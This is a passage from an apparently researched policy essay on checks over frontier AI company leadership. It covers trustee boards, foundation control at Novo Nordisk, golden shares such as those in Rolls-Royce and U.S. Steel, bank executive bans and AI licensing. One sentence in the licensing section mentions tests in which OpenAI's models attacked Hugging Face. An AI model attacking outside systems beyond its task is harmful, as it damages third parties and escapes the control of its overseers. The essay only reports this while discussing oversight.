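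The case supports half of Fried and Reiter's argument well. Directors whom Unilever could not remove imposed large costs on it, over a subject nobody had expected when it accepted them. Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors defeated their own purpose, but that happened for a different reason, which is that Unilever still controlled the staff, the chief executive and the Israeli business. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. With full control, the directors would probably have ended the sales, at great expense to Unilever.

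OpenAI's directors in 2023 had the legal control that the Ben & Jerry's board lacked, but the company's employees could leave. In both cases the guardians used their formal authority but did not have enough real authority to make their decisions last. Cohen does not think the guardians misused their position. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), he says the dispute is about whether the company will keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with".

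### What a termination vote does to the guardians' choice

A termination vote lets shareholders remove the guardians and undo what they did. The earlier model of a board under pressure can include this threat by adding t, the chance that shareholders end the trust in response to the chief executive's dismissal. As before, M is the gain to the mission from a new chief executive, D is the damage if staff and capital leave, p is the chance that they leave, and k is the personal loss to the guardians.

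Suppose that ending the trust brings back the old chief executive and the staff. The mission then neither gains M nor suffers D, and the guardians bear the cost k. They should go ahead if

(1 − t)(M − pD) > tk,

which means that p must be below

(M − tk / (1 − t)) / D.

With the same illustrative numbers as before (M = 30, D = 100, k = 20), the limit falls quickly as a termination vote becomes more likely.

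| Chance that shareholders end the trust (t) | Guardians go ahead if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 60% or more | They never go ahead |

At 50% the guardians are as cautious as a board with no insulation. But this result depends heavily on k. Fried assumes that guardians "don't want to be thrown out", which seems likely, but trustees who hold no shares and have demanding jobs elsewhere may not much mind losing the position. If k is 5, the limit at 50% is 0.25, and the vote barely deters them.

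A termination vote gives investors a remedy against reckless guardians that does not require a mass resignation or a lawsuit. It may also make investors more willing to fund a company with guardians. The drawback is that it lets investors overrule the guardians, whose main task is to overrule investors. Outsiders also would not see the vote's influence if trustees quietly dropped a plan because they expected to lose.

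Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic went public. They noted that the seven founders each appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company, and expected new share sales to reduce any power this gave them to block a vote to end the trust. Anthropic has since given the founders 50.1% of the general vote. If those votes count towards the 85% needed to end the trust, outside investors cannot end it alone.

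In the model, t would then be close to zero whenever the founders backed the trust. Fried and Reiter warn against this kind of full insulation. The value of t would be highest if the trust dismissed Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, so the termination vote would mainly protect the chief executive.

The listing may have removed another limit that Fried and Reiter identified. Under Anthropic's earlier charter, some board decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of a director chosen by investors. Four of seven directors make up 57%, which falls short of that threshold. The agreement listing those decisions was private, so outsiders could not tell whether it included dismissing the chief executive. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public.

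### A foundation that got its way at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the leaders of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, and the decision held. The foundation has about 28% of the company's capital but controls the company with about 77% of the votes, through shares with extra voting rights.

On 16 May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down after eight years as chief executive. It called the decision mutual and cited market difficulties and its share price, which had fallen by more than half since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Jørgensen's predecessor, joined the company's board as an observer. Mike Doustdar, who ran the international business, became chief executive in August.

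The foundation then sought quick and extensive changes to the board, while the directors wanted to add some new members and keep others for continuity. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November, with Sørensen as chair.

Some investors and governance specialists objected that the foundation was taking too much power from independent directors. But the investors could not outvote the foundation, and Novo Nordisk did not depend on them for money. It was very profitable and paid dividends, whereas OpenAI in 2023 needed investors to finance its next models.

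The foundation and OpenAI's board both had the legal power they needed, so voting control alone does not explain why the foundation succeeded and the board failed. Novo Nordisk's staff had much less reason to follow their leader out. The company's value lay in patents, factories and approved medicines that employees could not take with them, and no rival had offered to hire the whole workforce. Danish law also lets employees elect some of the directors, so staff were represented on the board without having to threaten to resign.

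The foundation also had a chair who had run the company for 16 years, a successor from within the company, and a public reason that any shareholder could check. Investors might dislike its methods, but they also wanted the company to recover. OpenAI's board did not explain its complaint about a popular chief executive whose company was growing fast.

This common interest limits what the case can show about AI. Fried and Reiter point out that three of the foundation's four aims, which include supporting medical research, require money from the company. The fourth is to give the company a stable basis for its business. The foundation removed leaders after the share price fell by more than half, whereas an AI trust might have to remove a chief executive who was making investors a lot of money.

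### What research on foundation-owned companies has found

Denmark has many such companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied them for decades. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations did no worse than the others on profitability or market value. Economic theory suggests that foundation-controlled companies should do badly, because nobody in charge profits personally and no bidder can take them over.

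*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than companies under other kinds of ownership. Such patience could help a company resist pressure for quick profits. But the lower turnover also suggests that an insulated owner usually makes a chief executive's job safer, and that Novo Nordisk's foundation acted unusually in 2025.

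In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separately a foundation and its company are run, and found that companies with more distance performed better. One explanation is that foundation directors who do not manage the business themselves judge its managers more objectively.

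On this measure, Anthropic's trust, whose trustees do not sit on the company's board, looks better designed than the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board. Novo Nordisk has reduced the separation between its board and its foundation's by making the foundation's chair its own. However, the study shows only an association, and successful companies may find it easier to keep the two boards separate.

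American evidence is less favourable. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls for the benefit of a school. In 2002 the trustees proposed to sell the company, and its shares rose over 25% more than market movements would have predicted. After Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order against the sale, the trustees abandoned it, and the shares fell 11.8% on the same measure. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that trust control was costing shareholders a great deal. However, part of the rise may have reflected what a buyer would pay for any similar company.

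All of these studies measure financial results, so they can show whether companies without ordinary owners are badly run, but not whether guardians prevent harm to the public. Most of the companies studied are also old, profitable and able to finance their own growth, and researchers could study only those that survived. A frontier AI company that must raise tens of billions of dollars gives its funders far more opportunity to bargain over control.

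### DeepMind's attempt to get a board of its own

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to create guardians after Google bought it in 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised the founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, an ethics board, but it never disclosed who sat on it. Over the following years the founders sought a separate legal structure with independent governance, like that of a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build.

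Google refused, and in 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that May. Google was paying for the research and saw little reason to give up control of the results. DeepMind had come to depend heavily on that money, and its 2019 accounts show that Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed.

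Ben & Jerry's had negotiated for its independent board while other buyers were still interested, but DeepMind's founders sought theirs after they had sold the company. They could have threatened to leave with their researchers, but they would have needed another backer willing to pay for the computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of both. He answers to Alphabet's management, and no trust or foundation can overrule him or them.

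## Golden shares

Unlike DeepMind's founders, governments that sell a company often keep some control from the start by holding a golden share. This single share lets its holder veto specified company decisions. Britain holds one in BAE Systems and France holds one in Thales, both defence companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

A golden share would give an outside body some power over an AI company, and staff and investors could not vote that power away. But most golden shares exist to prevent a foreign takeover, a move abroad or the sale of important assets. They rarely give the holder any say in who is chief executive.

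### How the veto works

Rolls-Royce makes the nuclear reactors for Britain's submarines, and the British government holds a £1 "Special Share" in the company. Under the company's articles of association, its basic rules, only a minister or someone acting for the Crown may hold this share (Rolls-Royce, 2022). The company needs the holder's written consent to wind itself up or to change certain protected articles, including the one that creates the share. Any such change legally counts as a change to the rights of the Special Share, so the other shareholders cannot make it without that consent, even if they all agree.

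The company also needs consent to sell all or a material part of its nuclear business or of the whole group. A part is material if it makes up at least 25% of net assets or average profits. Connected sales count together, so the board can't avoid the requirement by splitting a large sale into several small ones. If the minister asks, the auditors settle the figures.

The articles set a deadline for only one kind of decision, a change to Rolls-Royce's list of definitions. The minister has 20 business days to object that the change would harm the government's rights, and if the minister does not reply, the company can go ahead. The other decisions that need the minister's consent have no deadline. The company has to wait for written consent, so a minister can block a sale by not replying.

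After a refusal, the board can drop the plan or change it and ask again. Going ahead anyway would break the company's own rules. U.S. Steel's charter goes further. According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, it makes anything the company does without the required consent "null and void ab initio", meaning that the law treats it as never having happened. This remedy works well for a merger or an issue of shares, but a court cannot undo the publication of an AI model that thousands of people have already copied.

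### Why a veto rarely reaches the chief executive

A veto lets the holder of a golden share block a board's actions, but the holder cannot use it to remove a chief executive whom the directors want to keep, because the directors then have nothing to submit for approval.

The golden share in BAE Systems gives the minister slightly more control over who becomes chief executive. The company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three rules that it cannot change without the minister's consent: the chief executive and any executive chair must be British, most of the directors must be British, and no foreign investor may have more than 15% of the votes. The first rule excludes foreign candidates, but the minister cannot choose among the British ones or dismiss the person the board picks.

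Some golden shares come with a seat on the board. One director can hear what the other directors hear and argue with them, but needs support from some of them to win a vote. Anthropic's Class T share is related, but it lets its holder elect a majority of the directors and gives no veto over decisions.

| Company | Holder | What the holder can block | Directors the holder appoints | Say over the chief executive |
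|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce | British government | Winding up, large sales, changes to protected rules | None | None |
| BAE Systems | British government | Changes to the rules on nationality and foreign ownership | None | Must be British |
| U.S. Steel | US president | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad, cuts in promised investment | One | One vote on the board |
| Weibo's Chinese subsidiary | State-backed investor | Some content and financing decisions | One of three | None at the parent company |
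| Thomson Reuters | Independent company run by trustees | A sale of Reuters News, a hostile takeover | None | None, but the board consults it about the editor-in-chief |

### What the European court required

European law limits governments' use of these shares. In a series of rulings from 2002, the European Court of Justice held that a government's power to approve or veto company decisions restricts the free movement of capital, because it can deter people from investing in the company. A government may keep such a power if it protects a legitimate public interest and milder measures would not. The government must also tell companies the criteria in advance and let them challenge a refusal.

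France failed this test because its rules did not specify when the government would refuse consent, although the European Court of Justice accepted that securing petroleum supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim. Britain lost in 2003 over its share in the airports company BAA, which needed government consent to wind itself up or sell an airport. In 2006 the court also ruled against the Netherlands, even though the Dutch government had created its special shares under ordinary company law.

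The Belgian government held golden shares in two companies that ran gas and pipeline networks, and two government representatives on each board could propose that a minister annul a decision. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld this power because the companies could decide first and any objection from the minister had to meet strict time limits. It covered only decisions about strategic assets, and the minister had to give reasons that a court could review.

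Britain has left the EU, so these rulings would not apply to a new British golden share in an AI company, though they would apply to a French or German one. They are still a useful guide to drafting a golden share in any country. A short list of what the government can veto, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would all make it harder to use the veto for an unrelated purpose.

### The American share in U.S. Steel

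The US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's takeover. President Biden had blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, citing national security. President Trump reopened the case and allowed the purchase in June 2025, on condition that Nippon Steel invest $11 billion and give the government a golden share. The share has no end date and carries no claim on profits.

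While Trump is president, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for the listed decisions (Spotlight PA, 2025). Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. This contradicts the White House's statement that the share belonged to whoever was president.

The government soon used its veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Trump used the golden share to stop the closure. The company complied. Nobody needed to buy shares, win a shareholder vote or go to court, which makes Granite City the best recent evidence that a golden share can work quickly.

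In November, Trump also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's board seat and gave William Kimmitt, a trade official, the power to grant or refuse consent (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). Unless Trump decides otherwise, both keep these roles for as long as they work for the government, so Shapiro could lose his seat by losing his job, but investors cannot remove him. The board had seven members that July (AIST, *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors*, 2025), so Shapiro would need the support of several other directors to dismiss the chief executive.

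The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the golden share in U.S. Steel. Most national security agreements set fixed rules for a company, whereas a golden share lets the company argue its case each time and lets the government agree if circumstances have changed. The article also notes that a company has to consent to such a share. However, U.S. Steel consented when it needed the government's permission for a $15 billion sale.

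The government would find it harder to get a golden share in an AI company this way. The law it used covers foreign acquisitions of American businesses, and no foreign buyer is trying to take over OpenAI or Anthropic. The government would need a new law, or something else the company wanted enough to accept in exchange for a share.

### Small state stakes in China

China's government has used small stakes to gain board seats at subsidiaries of internet companies it already regulates. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. In 2020 Weibo, a social media company, sold 1% of a subsidiary to a state-backed investor, which also appoints one of three directors and can veto some decisions about content and financing.

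These stakes are in the subsidiaries that operate in China, so the state's directors do not vote on who runs the parent company. The stakes probably add little to the state's power to punish, since regulators could already fine the companies or shut down their services, but they give officials a regular part in managers' discussions of what users may see. For anyone designing a golden share in an AI company, the Chinese example suggests that a board seat at the right subsidiary may be more useful than a larger stake in the parent.

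### A golden share that no government holds

Reuters, the news agency, has had a golden share since it listed on the stock market in 1984. Its owners feared that a buyer might interfere with its journalism, so they gave the share to a separate company whose trustees must protect Reuters's independence and freedom from bias. This is probably the most useful existing arrangement for an AI company to copy, because the holder is independent of investors and the government.

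The trustees take no part in running the business. If someone they have not approved acquires 15% or more of the voting shares, or if anyone tries to take control with 30%, the trustees gain enough votes to defeat that person on any shareholder resolution. The company also needs their consent to sell Reuters News. Although the share is designed to protect journalism, the company only has to consult the trustees before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018).

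There are 14 to 18 trustees, and they must meet at least twice a year. A committee proposes new trustees. Its members include two judges of the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of press associations and two members of the Thomson Reuters board. This mix makes it hard for any one group to fill the seats with its allies. But two meetings a year would be far too few to supervise an AI company that may release several models in that time.

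The Reuters trustees refused to relax a 15% limit on shareholdings when outsiders tried to buy larger stakes. But in 2008 they let the Canadian company Thomson buy Reuters, which put the Thomson family in control, even though the trustees' first principle is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of one interest. They thought the sale would make Reuters financially safer, and the family promised in return to vote in line with the principles. The trustees check how the family plans to vote on each resolution.

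In 2018 the trustees supported the sale of most of Thomson Reuters's financial data business. The deal gave Reuters News a 30-year contract with the sold business and gave the trustees a stronger veto over any sale of the news agency. This shows how a body with a veto can win concessions that one with only a right to complain would not get, though critics could call the trustees' support for the sale a surrender.

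### Proposals for government stakes in AI companies

Several people proposed in 2026 that the US government should own part of the leading AI companies. Their plans mostly involve ordinary shares, and none of the best-known plans includes a golden share in the strict sense.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund that held the shares (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). The fund would also receive half of any shares a company issued later, including shares for employees. The plan includes voting rights and board seats (Fortune, 2026).

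Half the votes would usually be enough to choose a company's board, because other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. But the companies' voting rules could greatly reduce the fund's power. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the general vote, so the fund could not outvote the founders, and it could not vote on the four directors the trust elects. The law would have to override those rules as well as transfer the shares to give the public control.

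In talks that were still very preliminary in July, Sam Altman suggested the more modest step of giving the government 5% of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to give similar stakes, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports. Anthropic had not discussed one with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A 5% stake would not help the government remove Altman, since the OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that let it choose who sits on the board.

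Owning a stake in the company might even make the government less willing to restrain its chief executive. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) regards a shared interest with investors as an advantage. His plan would give the Treasury the same mix of shares that other investors hold and create no new kinds of share. That may be good tax policy, but a body that has to overrule investors should not gain and lose money with them.

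Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argues that public ownership gives companies more influence over the government. He gives the example of Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In his view, these stakes have made the country slower to act on climate change without making the companies greener. He would tax AI companies instead. His objection is much weaker against a golden share with no claim on profits, because its holder earns nothing when the company grows.

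The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake and claims that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". "Reliably" is too strong if the claim is meant to cover true golden shares. Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems have had golden shares since the 1980s and still compete around the world, though nobody knows how they would have done without them.

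### A worked example for an AI company

If an AI company gave a public body a golden share to check its chief executive, the list might look like this.

| Decision | Does it need consent? | What happens if the holder does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the company or merging it | Yes | The company must wait |
| Changing its safety purpose or the golden share's terms | Yes | The company must wait |
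| Publishing or selling the weights of its best models (the numbers that make them work) | Yes | The company must wait |
| Appointing a chief executive, or bringing back a dismissed one | Yes | The appointment stands after 20 business days |
| Naming an interim chief executive for up to 90 days | No | Not applicable |
| Dismissing the chief executive | No | Not applicable |
| Releasing a model on the company's own servers | No | Not applicable |

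The list includes publishing weights because a company cannot take them back. It leaves out ordinary releases because they happen often and the holder would need technical staff to judge each one.

Suppose events unfold as they did at OpenAI in 2023. On Friday the board dismisses the chief executive for misleading it. The dismissal needs no consent and takes effect at once, and the board names an interim replacement. By Monday most of the staff are threatening to leave, and on Wednesday the directors agree to bring back the old chief executive.

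At OpenAI, the directors' decision to reinstate the chief executive settled the matter. Under this golden share, they also need the holder's consent, and the holder has 20 business days to decide. Staff who want him back have to persuade the holder, which does not depend on them. Before deciding, the holder can ask the directors for their evidence and hear the chief executive's side.

If the holder of the golden share refuses a candidate for chief executive, the board must propose someone else. The clause would have to cover anyone who does the chief executive's job under another title. Otherwise, the directors could bring a rejected chief executive back as a "senior adviser" and let him run the company.

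The holder could not make the staff stay or stop a competitor from hiring them, and four weeks of uncertainty would give competitors time to try. In the earlier model of a board under pressure, the golden share removes the personal loss from standing firm, k, but does not reduce the damage, D, and the delay may raise the chance of departure, p.

The holder could do even less if it learned that the chief executive had hidden test results but the directors still supported him. It could complain, but it would have no decision to veto. It could threaten to refuse consent to an unrelated merger until he left, but a good clause should prevent that kind of misuse.

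Fixed terms would solve part of this problem. If the chief executive's contract lasted two years and each renewal needed the golden shareholder's consent, the shareholder could use its veto to remove him, though only once every two years. He would also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the shareholder between renewals.

Requiring the golden shareholder's consent for a dismissal would be a mistake because it would protect the chief executive from the board, which is the opposite of what the share is for. A president who held such a share could keep a political ally in the job against the directors' wishes.

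### Durability, secrecy and other uses of the veto

A company cannot easily remove a golden share. Anthropic's shareholders may be able to end its trust with a large enough vote, but Rolls-Royce's shareholders cannot end the government's Special Share. The minister, however, can make Rolls-Royce buy it back for £1 at any time with only a written notice, so a newly elected government could end the safeguard.

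A golden share could also give California's attorney general a clear veto over major changes at OpenAI, instead of only advance notice and the chance to sue.

The terms of a golden share may be hard for outsiders to check. U.S. Steel's charter is public, but the national security agreement behind it is not. The United Steelworkers, which represents about 11,000 of the company's employees, complained that it still did not know key parts of the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. Secrecy would be especially harmful at an AI company, where employees may have only days to choose between accepting the holder's decision and leaving.

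Granite City shows how broadly a government can interpret the purpose of a golden share. Trump acted within his powers, because the veto on plant closures was on the agreed list. But the legal reason for the share was national security, and its first known use was to save 800 jobs in a politically important industry. According to the Harvard Law Review article, the president decides what threatens national security, and courts cannot review that finding. At an AI company, a president could use similar discretion to hold up a merger until the company changed how its models discuss politics.

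An independent holder like the Reuters trustees would have less reason to do this, and its own rules could require it to publish its decisions. The company would still have to agree to create the share. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, that charter change would need Elon Musk's votes.

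## Regulators that can bar an executive or refuse a licence

A golden share needs the company's agreement, even if the government leaves it little choice, whereas a regulator gets its powers from legislation. Some of these powers apply to people and let the regulator remove a chief executive or keep someone out of the job. Others apply to activities and let it refuse permission to train or release a model, whoever runs the company.

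Bank regulators can bar an executive or refuse a licence, but AI regulators have much less power. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, though none lets a regulator remove an executive, and only the EU's lets a regulator take a model off the market.

### How American regulators remove bankers

A federal law, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), lets bank regulators remove a bank's executives, directors and employees and bar them from the industry. The regulator has to prove misconduct, a harmful effect and culpability.

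| What the regulator must prove | What counts |
|---|---|
| Misconduct | Breaking a law, an order or a written agreement with the regulator; an unsafe practice; or a breach of the person's duty to the bank |
| Effect | The bank lost money or probably will, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained from the misconduct |
| Culpability | Personal dishonesty, or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety |

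The regulator first sends the banker a written notice of the facts. An administrative law judge, who works for the government agencies, not the courts, normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later. The judge recommends a decision, but the agency's leaders make it. Their order takes effect after 30 days, and the banker has the same 30 days to appeal to a federal court. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

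If the bank or its depositors need immediate protection, the regulator can suspend the banker before the hearing. The banker then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension. A final order bars the banker from working at any insured bank without the regulators' consent. Violating the order can bring up to five years in prison. The regulator can still bring a case up to six years after the banker resigns.

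Contested cases can take far longer than this timetable suggests. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) served notice on Harry Calcutt, who had run a bank in Michigan, in 2013 and barred him in 2020. Part of the delay came from a Supreme Court ruling on how agencies appoint their judges, which required a second hearing. In 2023 the Supreme Court sent the case back because a lower court had upheld the order despite finding legal errors in the FDIC's reasoning, including on whether his conduct had caused the harm.

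The FDIC supervises somewhat under 3,000 banks and usually issues a few dozen orders a year barring people from banking. Many are against junior staff who stole money, and orders against the heads of large banks are very rare. The best-known case is John Stumpf, who was chief executive of Wells Fargo when its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty, but the ban did not remove him from his job because he had already resigned in 2016.

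### A power that already reaches some AI executives

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from running any listed company. A chief executive who knowingly misled shareholders about a model's dangers could face such a bar. The power now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX as well as Alphabet and Meta, since all four are listed. A bar would not stop anyone from running a private company, and OpenAI is still private.

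In September 2018 the SEC sought a bar against Elon Musk, then chairman and chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, over his claim that he had secured the money to take the company private. Tesla's shares fell about 14% the next day. The SEC settled within two days of suing. Musk gave up the chairmanship for three years, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million, but he stayed on as chief executive.

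The SEC's chairman said at the time that the agency had to consider ordinary shareholders, and that a company's future could depend on the skills of particular people. The SEC was well insulated from Tesla's staff and investors, who could not dismiss its chairman, but it still considered the damage that Musk's departure might do. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a chief executive's staff and investors believed that nobody else could run the company.

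### What a removal order could have changed at OpenAI

Suppose a regulator had held the same powers over AI companies in November 2023 that bank regulators hold over banks, and OpenAI's board had given it the evidence against Altman. Misleading the board could have counted as a breach of duty, and deliberate deception as personal dishonesty. The regulator would have had more trouble proving a harmful effect, since OpenAI's value was rising and nobody had shown that a model had hurt anyone. A law for AI companies would therefore need to count danger to the public as a harmful effect, just as the banking law counts danger to depositors.

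An immediate suspension would have kept Altman from running Microsoft's new AI group, making a mass departure less likely. It would also have given the directors time to present their evidence at a hearing where Altman could answer it.

An official could abuse the same power to punish a company for something else. A government in dispute with an AI company, as the Pentagon has been with Anthropic, might look for a reason to suspend the company's chief executive. The requirement to prove dishonesty or disregard for safety gives some protection, as does a judge's power to lift the suspension within days. Both safeguards also make it harder to remove an executive who is reckless in a way the law did not foresee.

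### Britain approves bank executives before they start

American regulators generally have to find a fault before they can remove the head of a healthy bank. Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, regulators must approve a person as fit and proper before that person can take a top job at a bank. The regime started with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, run it together.

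Each application lists the duties for which the executive will be accountable. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can punish the executive, but it must prove that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It can also limit an approval to a fixed period, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, and it can ban the executive from the industry. The executive can challenge these decisions before an independent tribunal.

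Senior managers must also be open and cooperative with the regulators. This rule would work well for AI companies, because a regulator could act against a chief executive for misleading it about a test result without having to show that the model had harmed anyone.

Jes Staley was penalised twice under the regime for his conduct as chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the two regulators fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. He left in 2021 after seeing their preliminary findings about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts for letting Barclays send it a misleading letter about that relationship. The tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025, nearly six years after the letter.

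Fines have been rare. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. He was about the second senior manager fined in the regime's first seven years. In the authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have little reason to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work, so the survey is weak evidence that approval deters misconduct.

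If OpenAI had needed regulators' approval before appointing a chief executive, its board could still have dismissed Altman without asking anyone, but it would have needed approval to bring him back. British rules let a firm fill an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks without approval, so under a similar rule Mira Murati or Emmett Shear could have taken over at once.

A regulator needs records to hold one executive responsible, because executives often share decisions or delegate them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes naming a person responsible for each important decision and recording beforehand who objected and what they said. If a catastrophe followed, a regulator could see whether the named person had ignored a warning. The paper recommends judging the quality of the decision, since punishing every bad outcome would teach executives to avoid responsibility.

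### What a licence could cover

After a removal order, the company can continue the same work under someone else. That is enough when the problem is one person's dishonesty, but not when any likely successor would release the same model. Requiring a licence gives the regulator authority over the work itself, and its effect depends on which activities require a licence.

| What needs a licence | What the regulator assesses | Main weakness |
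|---|---|---|
| Running a frontier AI company | Its managers, finances, security and safety procedures | Withdrawal would stop everything, so the regulator may be afraid to use it |
| A large training run | The plan, the computing power and the expected abilities | Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do |
| Using a finished model inside the company | Test results and safeguards | The company already has a dangerous model that someone could steal |
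| Releasing a model to the public | Test results, safeguards and likely misuse | It comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing |

A release licence would not have covered the tests in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that licensed training or internal use could have demanded better isolation earlier, but only if it had known which measures to require.

A company licence could also bring back authority over the chief executive. The regulator could require the chief executive to be fit and proper as a condition of the licence, as in British banking. It could then demand a replacement without closing the company.

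Regulators could require a licence for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because companies can measure that in advance. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals therefore call for reviewing the threshold at least once a year and eventually replacing it with a test of capabilities, according to The Decoder. A capability test follows the danger more closely, but it leaves companies less certain whether their next model will need a licence.

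A licensing law is incomplete until it specifies which tests count and what result leads to a refusal. Proposals for "pacing" AI development have the same measurement problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has yet worked out what that would mean in practice.

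Setting and enforcing licence conditions would make up most of a regulator's daily work. It might allow a training run only in a secure data centre, or a release only to vetted customers until further tests are complete. If a company broke a condition, the regulator could fine it, restrict the model, suspend the licence and finally withdraw the licence. Suspending the licence would achieve little once outsiders had downloaded the model.

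### Who would assess an application, and how quickly?

A regulator could test models itself or license private testers. Private firms might hire experts faster because they can pay more, but they would have reason to please the AI companies that choose them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed that evaluators be rated and assigned to companies, so that companies could not shop for lenient ones. A public official would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whoever does the testing.

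*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a plan for the US government's AI centre to run compulsory tests before each release. Under the plan, the centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the check would depend on the centre's staffing. The paper suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies.

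The number of review teams a regulator needs depends on how many models companies submit and how long each review takes. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and each review occupies one team for 60 days. A team can complete about six reviews a year, so the regulator needs five teams for the 30 applications. If each review takes 90 days, a team can complete about four a year, and the regulator needs eight teams.

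With only four teams for 90-day reviews, the regulator could complete about 16 of the 30 in a year. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the other 14 models would reach the public without a full review. If it counted as refusal, they would wait, and companies would complain, with some justification, that they were being delayed because the government had failed to hire enough reviewers. A sensible law could let routine updates through when the deadline passes but require approval for any model much more capable than those before it.

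### How a nuclear licence works

Under the traditional American system, a company needs one permit to build a nuclear reactor and a separate licence to operate it. It can also apply for both together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the design, the site and the company's ability to run the plant. An operating licence normally lasts 40 years and contains detailed technical limits. The commission keeps inspectors at each plant. It can change, suspend or revoke the licence, and can order an immediate shutdown if safety requires it.

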